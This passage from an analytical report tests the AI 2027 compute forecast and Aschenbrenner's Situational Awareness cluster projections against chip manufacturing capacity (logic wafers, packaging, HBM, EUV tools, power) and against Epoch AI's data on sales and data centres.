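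He thought logic wafers would be plentiful through 2027. He estimated that accelerators used at most 3 percent of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity in 2023. He calculated that even if chip production doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity, AI would need no more than about 40 percent of that capacity by 2027. After that, he expected wafers to become the limit and the growth of chip production to slow from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times.

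### Do the figures fit together?

Multiplying the first two rows of the table should give the third. The products are 2.0, 5.0, 11.0, 26.2 and 60 million, so only the 2026 figure is off, by 5 percent.

The final stock also fits the production figures. Dean assumes that chips last about four years, so the stock in December 2027 should equal everything made from 2024 on, which is 101 million H100e. The stocks for earlier years are slightly too low. They imply that owners had retired 5 million H100e by the end of 2026, although only 4 million existed at the end of 2023. With a four-year life, the stock at the end of 2026 would be 43 million instead of 40 million.

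The power figures are consistent too. Multiplying each year's output by Dean's power per H100e gives 64 GW for the 2027 stock, compared with 62 GW in the table. The spending figures fit less well. In 2025, 11 million H100e at his $25,000 each would cost $275 billion, but he gives $400 billion for the year. Companies pay for some buildings and power equipment before the chips arrive, which could explain part of the difference.

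### Could factories make 60 million H100e in 2027?

The simplest check is to take Dean's figure of 25 million H100-sized chips literally and count the wafers needed. Dean assumes 28 working chips per wafer, which would require 0.89 million logic wafers. The middle yields used earlier for Blackwell give about 33 chips per wafer after packaging losses, which would require 0.75 million. If each package holds two dies, as in a B300, the chips also need 0.87 million packaging wafers.

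TSMC could supply about 2 million packaging wafers in 2027 if its monthly capacity rises from 130,000 to 200,000. Chips that ship in 2027 use packaging capacity from about November 2026 to October 2027, which reduces the total to 1.8 million. AMD's server processors might take 0.27 million of those, leaving about 1.6 million for accelerators.

HBM supply in 2027 is harder to estimate. A low estimate of 4.3 billion GB assumes that memory makers only produce as much in 2027 as customers wanted in 2026. A high estimate of 6.2 billion GB assumes that they met all of 2026's demand and then raised output by 45 percent.

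| Input | Needed for 25 million H100-sized chips | Supply for 2027 | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, N5 and N3 combined | 0.75 million | 3.8 million (2025 output) | 20% |
| Packaging wafers | 0.87 million | 1.6 million | 54% |
| HBM at 80 GB per die | 2.2 billion GB | 4.3–6.2 billion GB | 36–52% |
| HBM at 144 GB per die | 4.0 billion GB | 4.3–6.2 billion GB | 65–93% |

The B300 and Rubin both have 144 GB of HBM per die. At that level, memory limits chip production, and the forecast's chips would take most of the HBM that factories could make. At the H100's 80 GB per die, packaging would be the limit instead, and the forecast would appear to fit comfortably within manufacturing capacity.

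This version of the check still uses chips that nobody makes. Dean expected the average 2027 chip to provide 2.4 H100e per H100-sized die. On the 8-bit measure, a B300 die provides about 1.3 and a Rubin die about 4, though Rubin's advantage may be smaller on the 16-bit numbers Dean used for his projection. The next table starts from the 60 million H100e and uses the 8-bit measure and real chips, including their CPUs and switches. For Rubin it uses the cautious figures of 6.4 per logic wafer and seven per packaging wafer. If N3 output is 1.5 to 1.9 million wafers in 2027 and AI companies get 86 percent, they will have 1.3 to 1.6 million.

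| Source of the 60 million H100e | N5 wafers | N3 wafers | Packaging wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B300s | 1.9M (78% of 2025 output) | none | 1.7M (104%) | 7.7 billion GB (124–179%) |
| All Rubins | none | 1.2M (73–90%) | 1.2M (74%) | 2.4 billion GB (39–56%) |
| 40 million from Rubins, 20 million from B300s | 0.6M (26%) | 0.8M (49–60%) | 1.35M (84%) | 4.2 billion GB (67–97%) |

Factories could not make 60 million H100e as B300s because there would not be enough memory. Counting by TPP, as Dean does, lowers the HBM needed to about 5.1 billion GB, but that is still 82 to 119 percent of supply. The forecast's compute could be manufactured if Rubins provided most of it. Packaging or memory would then limit production in the mixed case, and N3 wafers or packaging would limit it if every chip were a Rubin.

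Google's and Amazon's chips would make N3 capacity tighter than the table shows. At Chiam and colleagues' rate of 14 TPU v7s per wafer, an N3 wafer provides about 32 H100e if it is used for TPUs and 51 if it is used for Rubins. EUV tools are not a constraint in 2027. Making the 60 million H100e would take about 77 tools if all the chips were Rubins or 129 if they were all B300s, and chipmakers will have about 340 tools at the start of the year.

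Scaling up the last two rows until an input runs out gives a limit of roughly 60 to 80 million H100e for 2027. Dean's 60 million is at the bottom of that range. A better Rubin yield would raise the limit.

### Why the growth rate was about right

Dean's factor of 1.2 a year for manufacturing difficulty compounds to 1.73 over three years, which is close to what happened, though for a different reason. His main reason for applying it to packaging turned out to be wrong, because TSMC's CoWoS yields have improved since 2024, but chips now need more packaging and memory per die. An H100 packaging wafer carries 28 computing dies and a Rubin wafer carries 14 to 18, so each die takes 1.6 to 2 times as much packaging. Memory per die has grown 1.8-fold, from 80 GB to 144 GB.

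The AI 2027 compute forecast assumed that capacity would double every year, which was somewhat high. TSMC's full-year CoWoS capacity grew about 2.1-fold in 2025 and 1.85-fold in 2026, and its plans imply about 1.7-fold growth in 2027. HBM output in gigabytes grew at most 1.5- to 1.9-fold in 2026.

The bonus for AI-designed chips is less plausible. In AI 2027, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027. An AI that became good enough in March would add to that year's output only if it helped finish a new design by late July, when the last logic wafers for 2027's chips start production. Without the bonus, Dean's 25 million H100-sized chips would provide 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

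Dean describes one such design, an inference chip with as much silicon as 60 H100s and 17.8 terabytes of HBM. That is 178 GB per H100e, five times Rubin's ratio. He expects the leading company to have the equivalent of 10,000 of these chips running research agents by the end of 2027. They would need 3 to 5 percent of the year's HBM supply, so even a memory-heavy design would not make the forecast infeasible at that scale. The 17.8-terabyte figure is doubtful, because Dean's note on the chip lists 360 stacks of 24 GB, which total only 8.6 terabytes.

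### Logic became scarce sooner than Dean expected

Dean was right that packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, limited production in 2025. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion. Dean also called it very unlikely that wafers would become a bottleneck within three years, but in January 2026 TSMC's management named its own wafer supply as the main limit on AI.

Dean made only a small error in counting wafers. His 9 million H100-sized chips for 2025 would take about 320,000 wafers at 28 chips per wafer, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four largest US designers used about 380,000. His larger mistake was to compare this need with the combined wafer supply of N5 and N3. AI companies are moving to N3, which supplied little more than a third of that total in 2025. Dean's count also leaves out CPUs and switches. Chiam and colleagues estimate AI's share of N3 in 2026 at just under 60 percent,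 already above the 40 percent that Dean gave as a ceiling for both nodes in 2027.

If the same 25 million H100-sized chips were all made on N3 as 12.5 million Rubins, they would need about 1.95 million wafers at Chiam and colleagues' rate, more than TSMC is likely to make for all its customers in 2027. Dean's output is possible only because Rubin provides more compute per die than he expected, so 60 million H100e takes 7.5 million Rubins instead of 12.5 million.

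AI's share of TSMC's revenue has grown quickly, reaching about a third by July 2026 (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). That share can't be compared directly with Dean's 3 percent for 2023, because AI customers buy the most expensive wafers and pay for packaging too. Still, AI could hardly bring in a third of revenue while using a negligible share of advanced capacity.

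The mistake matters most for the years after 2027. If production grows by a factor of 1.25 a year and efficiency by 1.35, output would rise from 60 million H100e in 2027 to about 101 million in 2028. That nearly matches the earlier example of 100 million H100e from Rubins in 2028, which was barely feasible and depended on new N3 fabs opening on time. Dean's slowdown is therefore about the right size, but for chips on N3 it is starting earlier than he thought.

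### The forecast against events

Epoch AI's sales data can be added up by year and compared with Dean's table. The 2026 figures are extrapolated from You's estimate of 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales, and they could easily be off by 10 million.

| | Dean's forecast | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2023 | 2 million H100e | 1.3 million |
| Output in 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million |
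| Output in 2025 | 11 million | about 14 million |
| Output in 2026 | 25 million | about 35 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20–21 million sold, 16 million running |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | about 55 million sold, 43 million running |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was between the number of H100e sold and the number running. Epoch AI estimates the number running by assuming that chips go into service a quarter after they are sold. Dean calls his stock "available", which could mean sold or running.

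The agreement is partly luck, because two errors cancelled. Dean's starting figure of 4 million H100e at the end of 2023 was too high, and Dean's forecast for 2025 output was about 3 million too low. Epoch AI's data for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million, though they leave out chips sold before 2022 and some smaller designers. For 2023 alone, the two nearly agree on Nvidia, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million. Dean put the rest of the market at 0.8 million, mostly Google's TPUs, but Epoch AI counts fewer than 0.2 million H100e of TPUs that year.

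Dean's choice of unit, TPP, makes the forecast look slightly lower still. TPP rates the B300 higher than the 8-bit measure does, and companies had bought perhaps 1.5 million B300s by the end of 2025. Counting them in TPP would add about 2 million H100e to Epoch AI's total.

For 2026 the forecast again looks too low for chips sold and about right for chips running. Li's finding that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year provides a rough check on the second figure. If his year ended in September 2026, the 16.5 million H100e sold by September 2025 would have grown to 43 million, and most of those chips should be running by December. Google's chips are part of the reason sales look higher than forecast. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as Dean had estimated for the whole world in 2023.

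The forecast for December 2027 now seems easy to reach if it counts chips sold. To get from 55 million to 100 million H100e, suppliers would have to sell 45 million in 2027, less than Dean's 60 million. If all 100 million have to be running by December, companies would have to buy them by about September, which would take sales of roughly 65 million over the whole year. That is within the 60 to 80 million that factories could probably make. Sales growth will probably slow in 2027, because another year of 2.5-fold growth would mean sales of 87 million, slightly above that range.

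In early 2026 the AI Futures Project also graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged that compute growth was "mostly on pace" with the scenario, while quantitative measures as a whole were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Seven of the fifteen graded predictions were about compute, and giving every prediction equal weight raised the average to 75 percent, so compute did better than the other measures. The group had an interest in grading itself well, but Epoch AI's data support its judgment on compute.

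Since then the group's view of AI progress has changed far more than the outlook for chips. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule, if estimates by the evaluator METR are right. Faster research could not add many chips in 2027, because most of the factories and machines that will make them are already in place or on order.

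### How Europe 2031 reuses the forecast

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about Europe's position in AI, bases its compute figures on the AI Futures Project's work. The project's 2025 forecast reached 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. Juijn and colleagues expect supply limits, mainly EUV lithography, to slow growth from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, so they project about 370 GW in 2031. According to an earlier draft, they got this figure by taking the AI Futures Project's lowered forecast of 300 GW by 2030 and extending it by a year with an S-shaped growth curve.

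Measuring compute in gigawatts avoids the question of which H100e to use, but estimates of power also differ. Juijn and colleagues start from about 30 GW of AI data centre capacity at the beginning of 2026, twice the 15 GW in Dean's table. Dividing 30 GW by the 16 to 21 million H100e that companies had running or had bought gives 1.4 to 1.9 kilowatts each, compared with about 0.8 in Dean's forecast. Some of the 30 GW may be in buildings still waiting for chips. Even so, Dean probably underestimated how much power his stock would need, so 62 GW may not be enough for his 100 million H100e.

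To test their projection, Juijn and colleagues estimate that the world's EUV tools could make 780 to 870 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 GW if AI got half of the capacity. Their projected 373 GW fits within that half only because they compare the compute in use at the end of 2031 with total production over six years. If chips last four years, as Dean assumed, those made in 2026 and 2027 will be out of use by the end of 2031. Factories would then have to make all 373 GW from 2028 on, in addition to perhaps 85 GW in 2026 and 2027. The total is about 460 GW, or 53 to 59 percent of EUV capacity.

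It is uncertain whether AI can get that much. The energy research firm Enverus estimates that AI used 20 to 25 percent of EUV capacity in 2025 and expects that share to reach only about 30 percent by 2030. At 30 percent, the tools would make 235 to 260 GW of AI chips over the six years. That forecast may be too low, because AI companies have already outbid phone makers for N3 wafers, and AI would be using more than half of all EUV capacity by about 2028 if its use kept doubling. The projection for 2031 is possible, but with less margin than Juijn and colleagues suggest.

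### Who gets the chips

AI 2027 needs factories to make 100 million H100e and one company to have a large share of them. Dean used OpenAI as his example and expected its share of the world's compute to grow from about 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027. So far OpenAI is on course. Dean forecast that the leading company would have 9 percent of 18 million H100e in late 2025, or 1.6 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million.

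If 35 million H100e are sold in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, OpenAI would need 14 to 19 percent of them to have 15 to 20 million by the end of 2027. In 2025 it got about 9 percent of new chips. Its fleet has quadrupled in each of the last two years, so this is possible, but it depends on money and contracts, which wafer counts don't measure. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has to rent from some of these companies while competing with others.

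Dean expected China to keep about 13 percent of the world's compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States.

Owning chips also does not determine how a company uses them. Dean forecast that the leading company would finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026. The largest run known as of July 2026, for Grok 4, used about an eighth of that. The AI Futures Project judged that compute was on pace, with the largest training run as the one likely exception, but warned that companies disclose too little to rule out a bigger run.

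## Checking the trillion-dollar cluster in Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his projections in June 2024 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and called them back-of-the-envelope calculations. They run to 2030, so checking them means judging unbuilt factories and unfinished chip designs. By contrast, Dean's forecast ends in December 2027, and most of the factories that will make its chips already exist.

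### One cluster and the world's output

One of Aschenbrenner's two projections is for the largest training cluster, the group of chips that trains a single model. He starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and multiplies its computing power by ten every two years, or about 3.2 times a year.

| Year | Largest training cluster | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 H100e | $500 million | 10 MW |
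| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The other projection in *Situational Awareness* covers all accelerators shipped in a year, for every customer and use. It has investment in them growing more slowly, doubling each year.

| Year | World shipments | AI investment | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge wafer output |
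|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5–10 million H100e | $150 billion | 5–10% |
| 2026 | tens of millions | $500 billion | 25% |
| 2028 | 100 million | $2 trillion | 100% |
| 2030 | many hundreds of millions | $8 trillion | 400% |

Both tables include 100 million H100e. This is the whole world's output in 2028 but one company's cluster in 2030, so a reader who mixes up the tables could date the trillion-dollar cluster two years too early.

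Aschenbrenner's assumptions allow more precise figures for the vague entries. He counts 250,000 N5 and N3 wafers a month at TSMC and 35 H100s per wafer. A quarter of a year's output would then make 26 million H100s, and four times a year's output would make 420 million. The check below uses 25 million for 2026 and 400 million for 2030. On these figures, the largest cluster takes 4 percent of a year's shipments in 2026, 10 percent in 2028 and 25 percent in 2030.

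### What Aschenbrenner said about chips

Aschenbrenner thought chips would probably be a smaller constraint than power. AI used less than 10 percent of TSMC's leading-edge production, so AI companies could grow by taking wafers from other buyers. In his table, by 2028 they need as much as TSMC's entire leading-edge output in 2024, and he expected TSMC to need massive new investment in fabs to meet demand in 2030.

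Situational Awareness also claimed that a full year of TSMC's output could already supply the logic chips for the trillion-dollar cluster. That was nearly right. At 33 working H100s per wafer, close to the essay's figure of 35, the cluster's 100 million H100s would take 3.0 million wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that the world made 2.5 million N3 and N5 wafers in 2024. But the H100s would also take 4.0 million packaging wafers, thirteen times TSMC's packaging capacity that year, and six or seven times that year's HBM.

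Aschenbrenner knew that packaging and memory were the immediate limits, and expected both to be "comparatively 'easy' to scale". He was largely right about packaging. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia's allocation of CoWoS packaging will rise from 53,000 wafers in 2023 to 595,000 in 2026, according to figures reproduced in Martin Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* Memory has been harder to scale, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030.

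Aschenbrenner expected logic supply to limit AI later than it did. By January 2026, TSMC was calling its own wafer supply the main limit on AI. Like Dean, he had compared AI's needs with the combined capacity of several nodes instead of N3 alone.

*Situational Awareness* is also inconsistent about the number of new fabs. It says that TSMC would need to build dozens of "Gigafabs", each costing about $20 billion and starting 100,000 wafers a month. But four times its figure for 2024 capacity is one million wafers a month, which is only ten Gigafabs.

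His price looks low. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, TSMC invested $150 billion over five years, which paid for all of N5 and N3 and for advanced packaging. TSMC made about 285,000 N5 and N3 wafers a month in 2025, so it invested at most $53 billion per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Some of the money went to other things, so the true figure is lower, but probably still well above $20 billion.

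### Converting the 2028 and 2030 rows

The next table converts both projections into manufacturing inputs, using the same yields as the running example. For 2030 it adds a hypothetical chip with twice Rubin's computing power from the same amount of silicon, packaging and memory. On Dean's trend of 1.35 times a year, compute per unit of silicon would double in a little over two years.

| Projection | Chip | Packages | Logic wafers | Packaging wafers | HBM (billion GB) |
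|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 cluster (10 million H100e) | H100 | 10 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 million | 0.9 |
| | Rubin | 1.25 million | 0.2 million | 0.2 million | 0.4 |
| 2028 shipments or 2030 cluster (100 million) | H100 | 100 million | 3.0 million | 4.0 million | 8.9 |
| | Rubin | 12.5 million | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 4.0 |
| 2030 shipments (400 million) | H100 | 400 million | 12 million | 16 million | 36 |
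| | Rubin | 50 million | 7.8 million | 7.9 million | 16 |
| | Twice Rubin | 25 million | 3.9 million | 4.0 million | 8.0 |

The logic column understates the gain from Rubin. Its Rubin wafer counts use Chiam and colleagues' figure of 6.4 Rubins per wafer, which seems to include CPUs and switches, while the H100 rows count only the accelerator's own dies. If we count only the accelerator's dies for both chips, Rubin needs a quarter as many wafers as the H100.

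The 2028 cluster would be easy to manufacture with either chip. Even with H100s, it would need about 60 percent of TSMC's 2025 packaging capacity.

The 2028 shipments are much closer to likely supply that year. The table compares the two, assuming that N3 output grows 25 percent a year from 2026, that AI companies get 86 percent of it, and that HBM output grows 45 percent in 2028.

| Input for 100 million H100e in 2028 | As H100s | As Rubins |
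|---|---|---|
| Logic | 125% of 2025's N5 output | 97% of AI's N3 supply |
| Packaging | 142% | 71% |
| HBM | 99–143% | 44–65% |

The projection isn't feasible with H100s, because there would be too little logic and packaging capacity, and probably too little memory. It is barely feasible with Rubins, and logic is the tightest constraint. A reader who converted the figure using H100s, the standard chip when Aschenbrenner wrote, would therefore wrongly reject the projection.

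The choice of chip matters more for 2030. Made as H100s, 400 million H100e would take 24 times TSMC's 2025 packaging capacity. The hypothetical chip would cut that to six times, and current forecasts put TSMC at more than four times its 2025 capacity by 2028. Holding the chip fixed therefore makes the packaging requirement four times larger. Aschenbrenner also held the chip fixed in his wafer column, where 2030 takes four times TSMC's 2024 output. With the better chip, 2030 would take 3.9 million wafers, about what the world made on N5 and N3 in 2025.

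Aschenbrenner assumes one kilowatt per H100e, which gives the 2030 cluster its 100 gigawatts. At about 350,000 Rubins per gigawatt, the same compute would also need less power, about 36 gigawatts.

The memory saving is the least certain, because designers may not keep memory at 288 GB per package. If memory per package doubled along with compute, the hypothetical chip would need as much HBM per H100e as Rubin does.

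### The 2026 row against events

Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The next table compares its record-holders with Aschenbrenner's trend, counted from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

| Date | Largest site | Measured or planned (H100e) | Aschenbrenner's trend (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
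| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 270,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 780,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 1.3 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 4.9 million |

The match is very close. Epoch AI's own fit is growth of 3.3 times a year, although simulations that allow for errors in the data gave 2.3 to 5.1 times. The 2026 row lists one million H100e, and Colossus 2 has passed that.

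However, a data centre may not be a single training cluster. SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2, so the largest group of chips training one model could total well below 1.5 million H100e. Companies can also link several sites for one training run, though Epoch AI says this is still uncommon.

Growth in the largest site looks slower in the near future. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The trend reaches 10 million H100e in August 2028, which would require a site 2.7 times the size of Hyperion about seven months after Hyperion is due.

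The cost and power estimates are also roughly right. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100e, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100e, and at that price the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumed computing power per dollar would improve by about 35 percent a year, which would bring the cost down to $1.5 trillion by 2030.

World shipments have also kept up with the essay. In Epoch AI's data, shipments were 5.3 million H100e in 2024, at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. They were 14 million in 2025, slightly above the roughly 13 million expected if shipments doubled every year to reach 25 million in 2026. The estimate for 2026 is about 35 million, but it could easily be 10 million too high, in which case shipments would match the essay's 25 million. Colossus 2 is about 4 percent of the 35 million, the same share as in the essay.

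Investment is further ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, twice his figure.

Published reviews of the essay are useful mainly as guides to what to look up; in one, from March 2026, the AI model Claude did most of the analysis. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, from May, Philipp Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that power, rather than chips, would be the binding constraint, and points to six-year lead times for large gas turbines. Power is scarce, but Chiam and colleagues reported in March that the largest cloud companies would build more if they could get the silicon. Dylan Patel, their firm's chief executive, also doubts that power will be the final limit, according to Wallstreetcn's *The computing power bottleneck has shifted from CoWoS to EUV* (2026). Aschenbrenner's ranking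 of chips as a lesser constraint than power is therefore one of the weaker parts of his forecast so far.

### What the 2030 row would take

AI companies are getting about 0.9 million N3 wafers in 2026. If their share of wafers at N3 and newer nodes rises from 60 to 90 percent by 2030, and total output at those nodes grows by 15 to 25 percent a year, they would get 2.4 to 3.3 million wafers in 2030. If each wafer makes 6.4 packages, each with twice Rubin's compute, that is 240 to 340 million H100e.

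"Many hundreds of millions" is therefore about the right size, but reaching 400 million would require wafer output to grow 30 percent a year for four years. TSMC's N2 ramp could push growth that high for a while, though phone makers will take many of the early N2 wafers. If chips stopped improving after Rubin, output would have to grow 55 percent a year, and no large base of advanced capacity has grown that fast.

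Memory may be a tighter limit than logic. Each Rubin takes about 0.7 of a DRAM wafer for its HBM and its share of the CPUs' ordinary memory, so 25 million packages with the same memory would take 18 million wafers. Judging by HBM's share of DRAM wafers, the world makes roughly 20 million of them in 2026. Growth of 6 percent a year would raise that to 25 million, and AI would need about 70 percent of them. Denser memory would lower that share, but the scenario would still depend on many new memory plants or on far less memory for phones and PCs.

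EUV tools look like less of a problem, since 25 million packages would need about 255 of the roughly 750 tools that chipmakers could have by the end of 2030.

The single cluster is easier to make than the world's shipments. With the hypothetical chip, 100 million H100e would take 6.25 million packages and about one million logic wafers, slightly more than all AI companies' combined N3 wafers in 2026. But one customer would need 30 to 40 percent of a year's output, or would have to collect chips for more than a year. OpenAI got about 9 percent of new chips in 2025.

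Other forecasts put the largest cluster well below Aschenbrenner's.

- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates to a leading system in June 2030 with 2 million chips, costing $200 billion and drawing 9 gigawatts. At twice Rubin's compute per chip, that is 32 million H100e.
- Elon Musk has set xAI a target of 50 million H100e in five years, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs*. That is half of Aschenbrenner's cluster, for a whole company.
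- Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*, an investor site's notes on SemiAnalysis forecasts, has the world adding 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029. Aschenbrenner's cluster would draw all of that at his one kilowatt per H100e, or more than a third of it if made of Rubins.

Money could also run short. If AI investment started at $1 trillion in 2026 and grew 70 percent a year, the recent pace at the largest cloud companies, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, the total Aschenbrenner projected. That would be 7 or 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI argues that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the economy dramatically.

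For the cluster to be running at the end of 2030, its last chips have to ship by about September 2030, which leaves a quarter for installation. If suppliers deliver the chips over a year, the first ones have to ship in October 2029. The table works back from those dates, using the time it took to build recent plants.

| New capacity | Decide by, to supply the first chips | Decide by, to supply the last chips |
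|---|---|---|
| Logic fab on a new site | May 2026 to May 2027 | April 2027 to April 2028 |
| Logic fab on a prepared site | September 2027 to February 2028 | August 2028 to January 2029 |
| Memory plant like SK hynix's M15X | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Packaging machines for an existing building | August to October 2028 | July to September 2029 |

These dates are for a plant's first output. A new fab takes another year or two to reach full production, so a fab on a new site had to be approved by 2025 or early 2026 to run at full capacity for the whole period. The 2030 projection therefore depends mainly on fabs that TSMC has already started or can add on sites it has prepared.

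Memory makers have the most capacity left to order. If HBM used 5 million DRAM wafers in 2026 and 11 million in 2030, the increase would be about 500,000 wafers a month. That would take about sixteen plants of the size SK hynix originally planned for M15X, or fewer if memory makers convert some ordinary DRAM capacity. SK hynix's Yongin site, with four larger fabs planned, could cover much of the increase if the company fills them quickly. For the rest, memory makers would have to commit to new plants in 2027 or, at the latest, early 2028.
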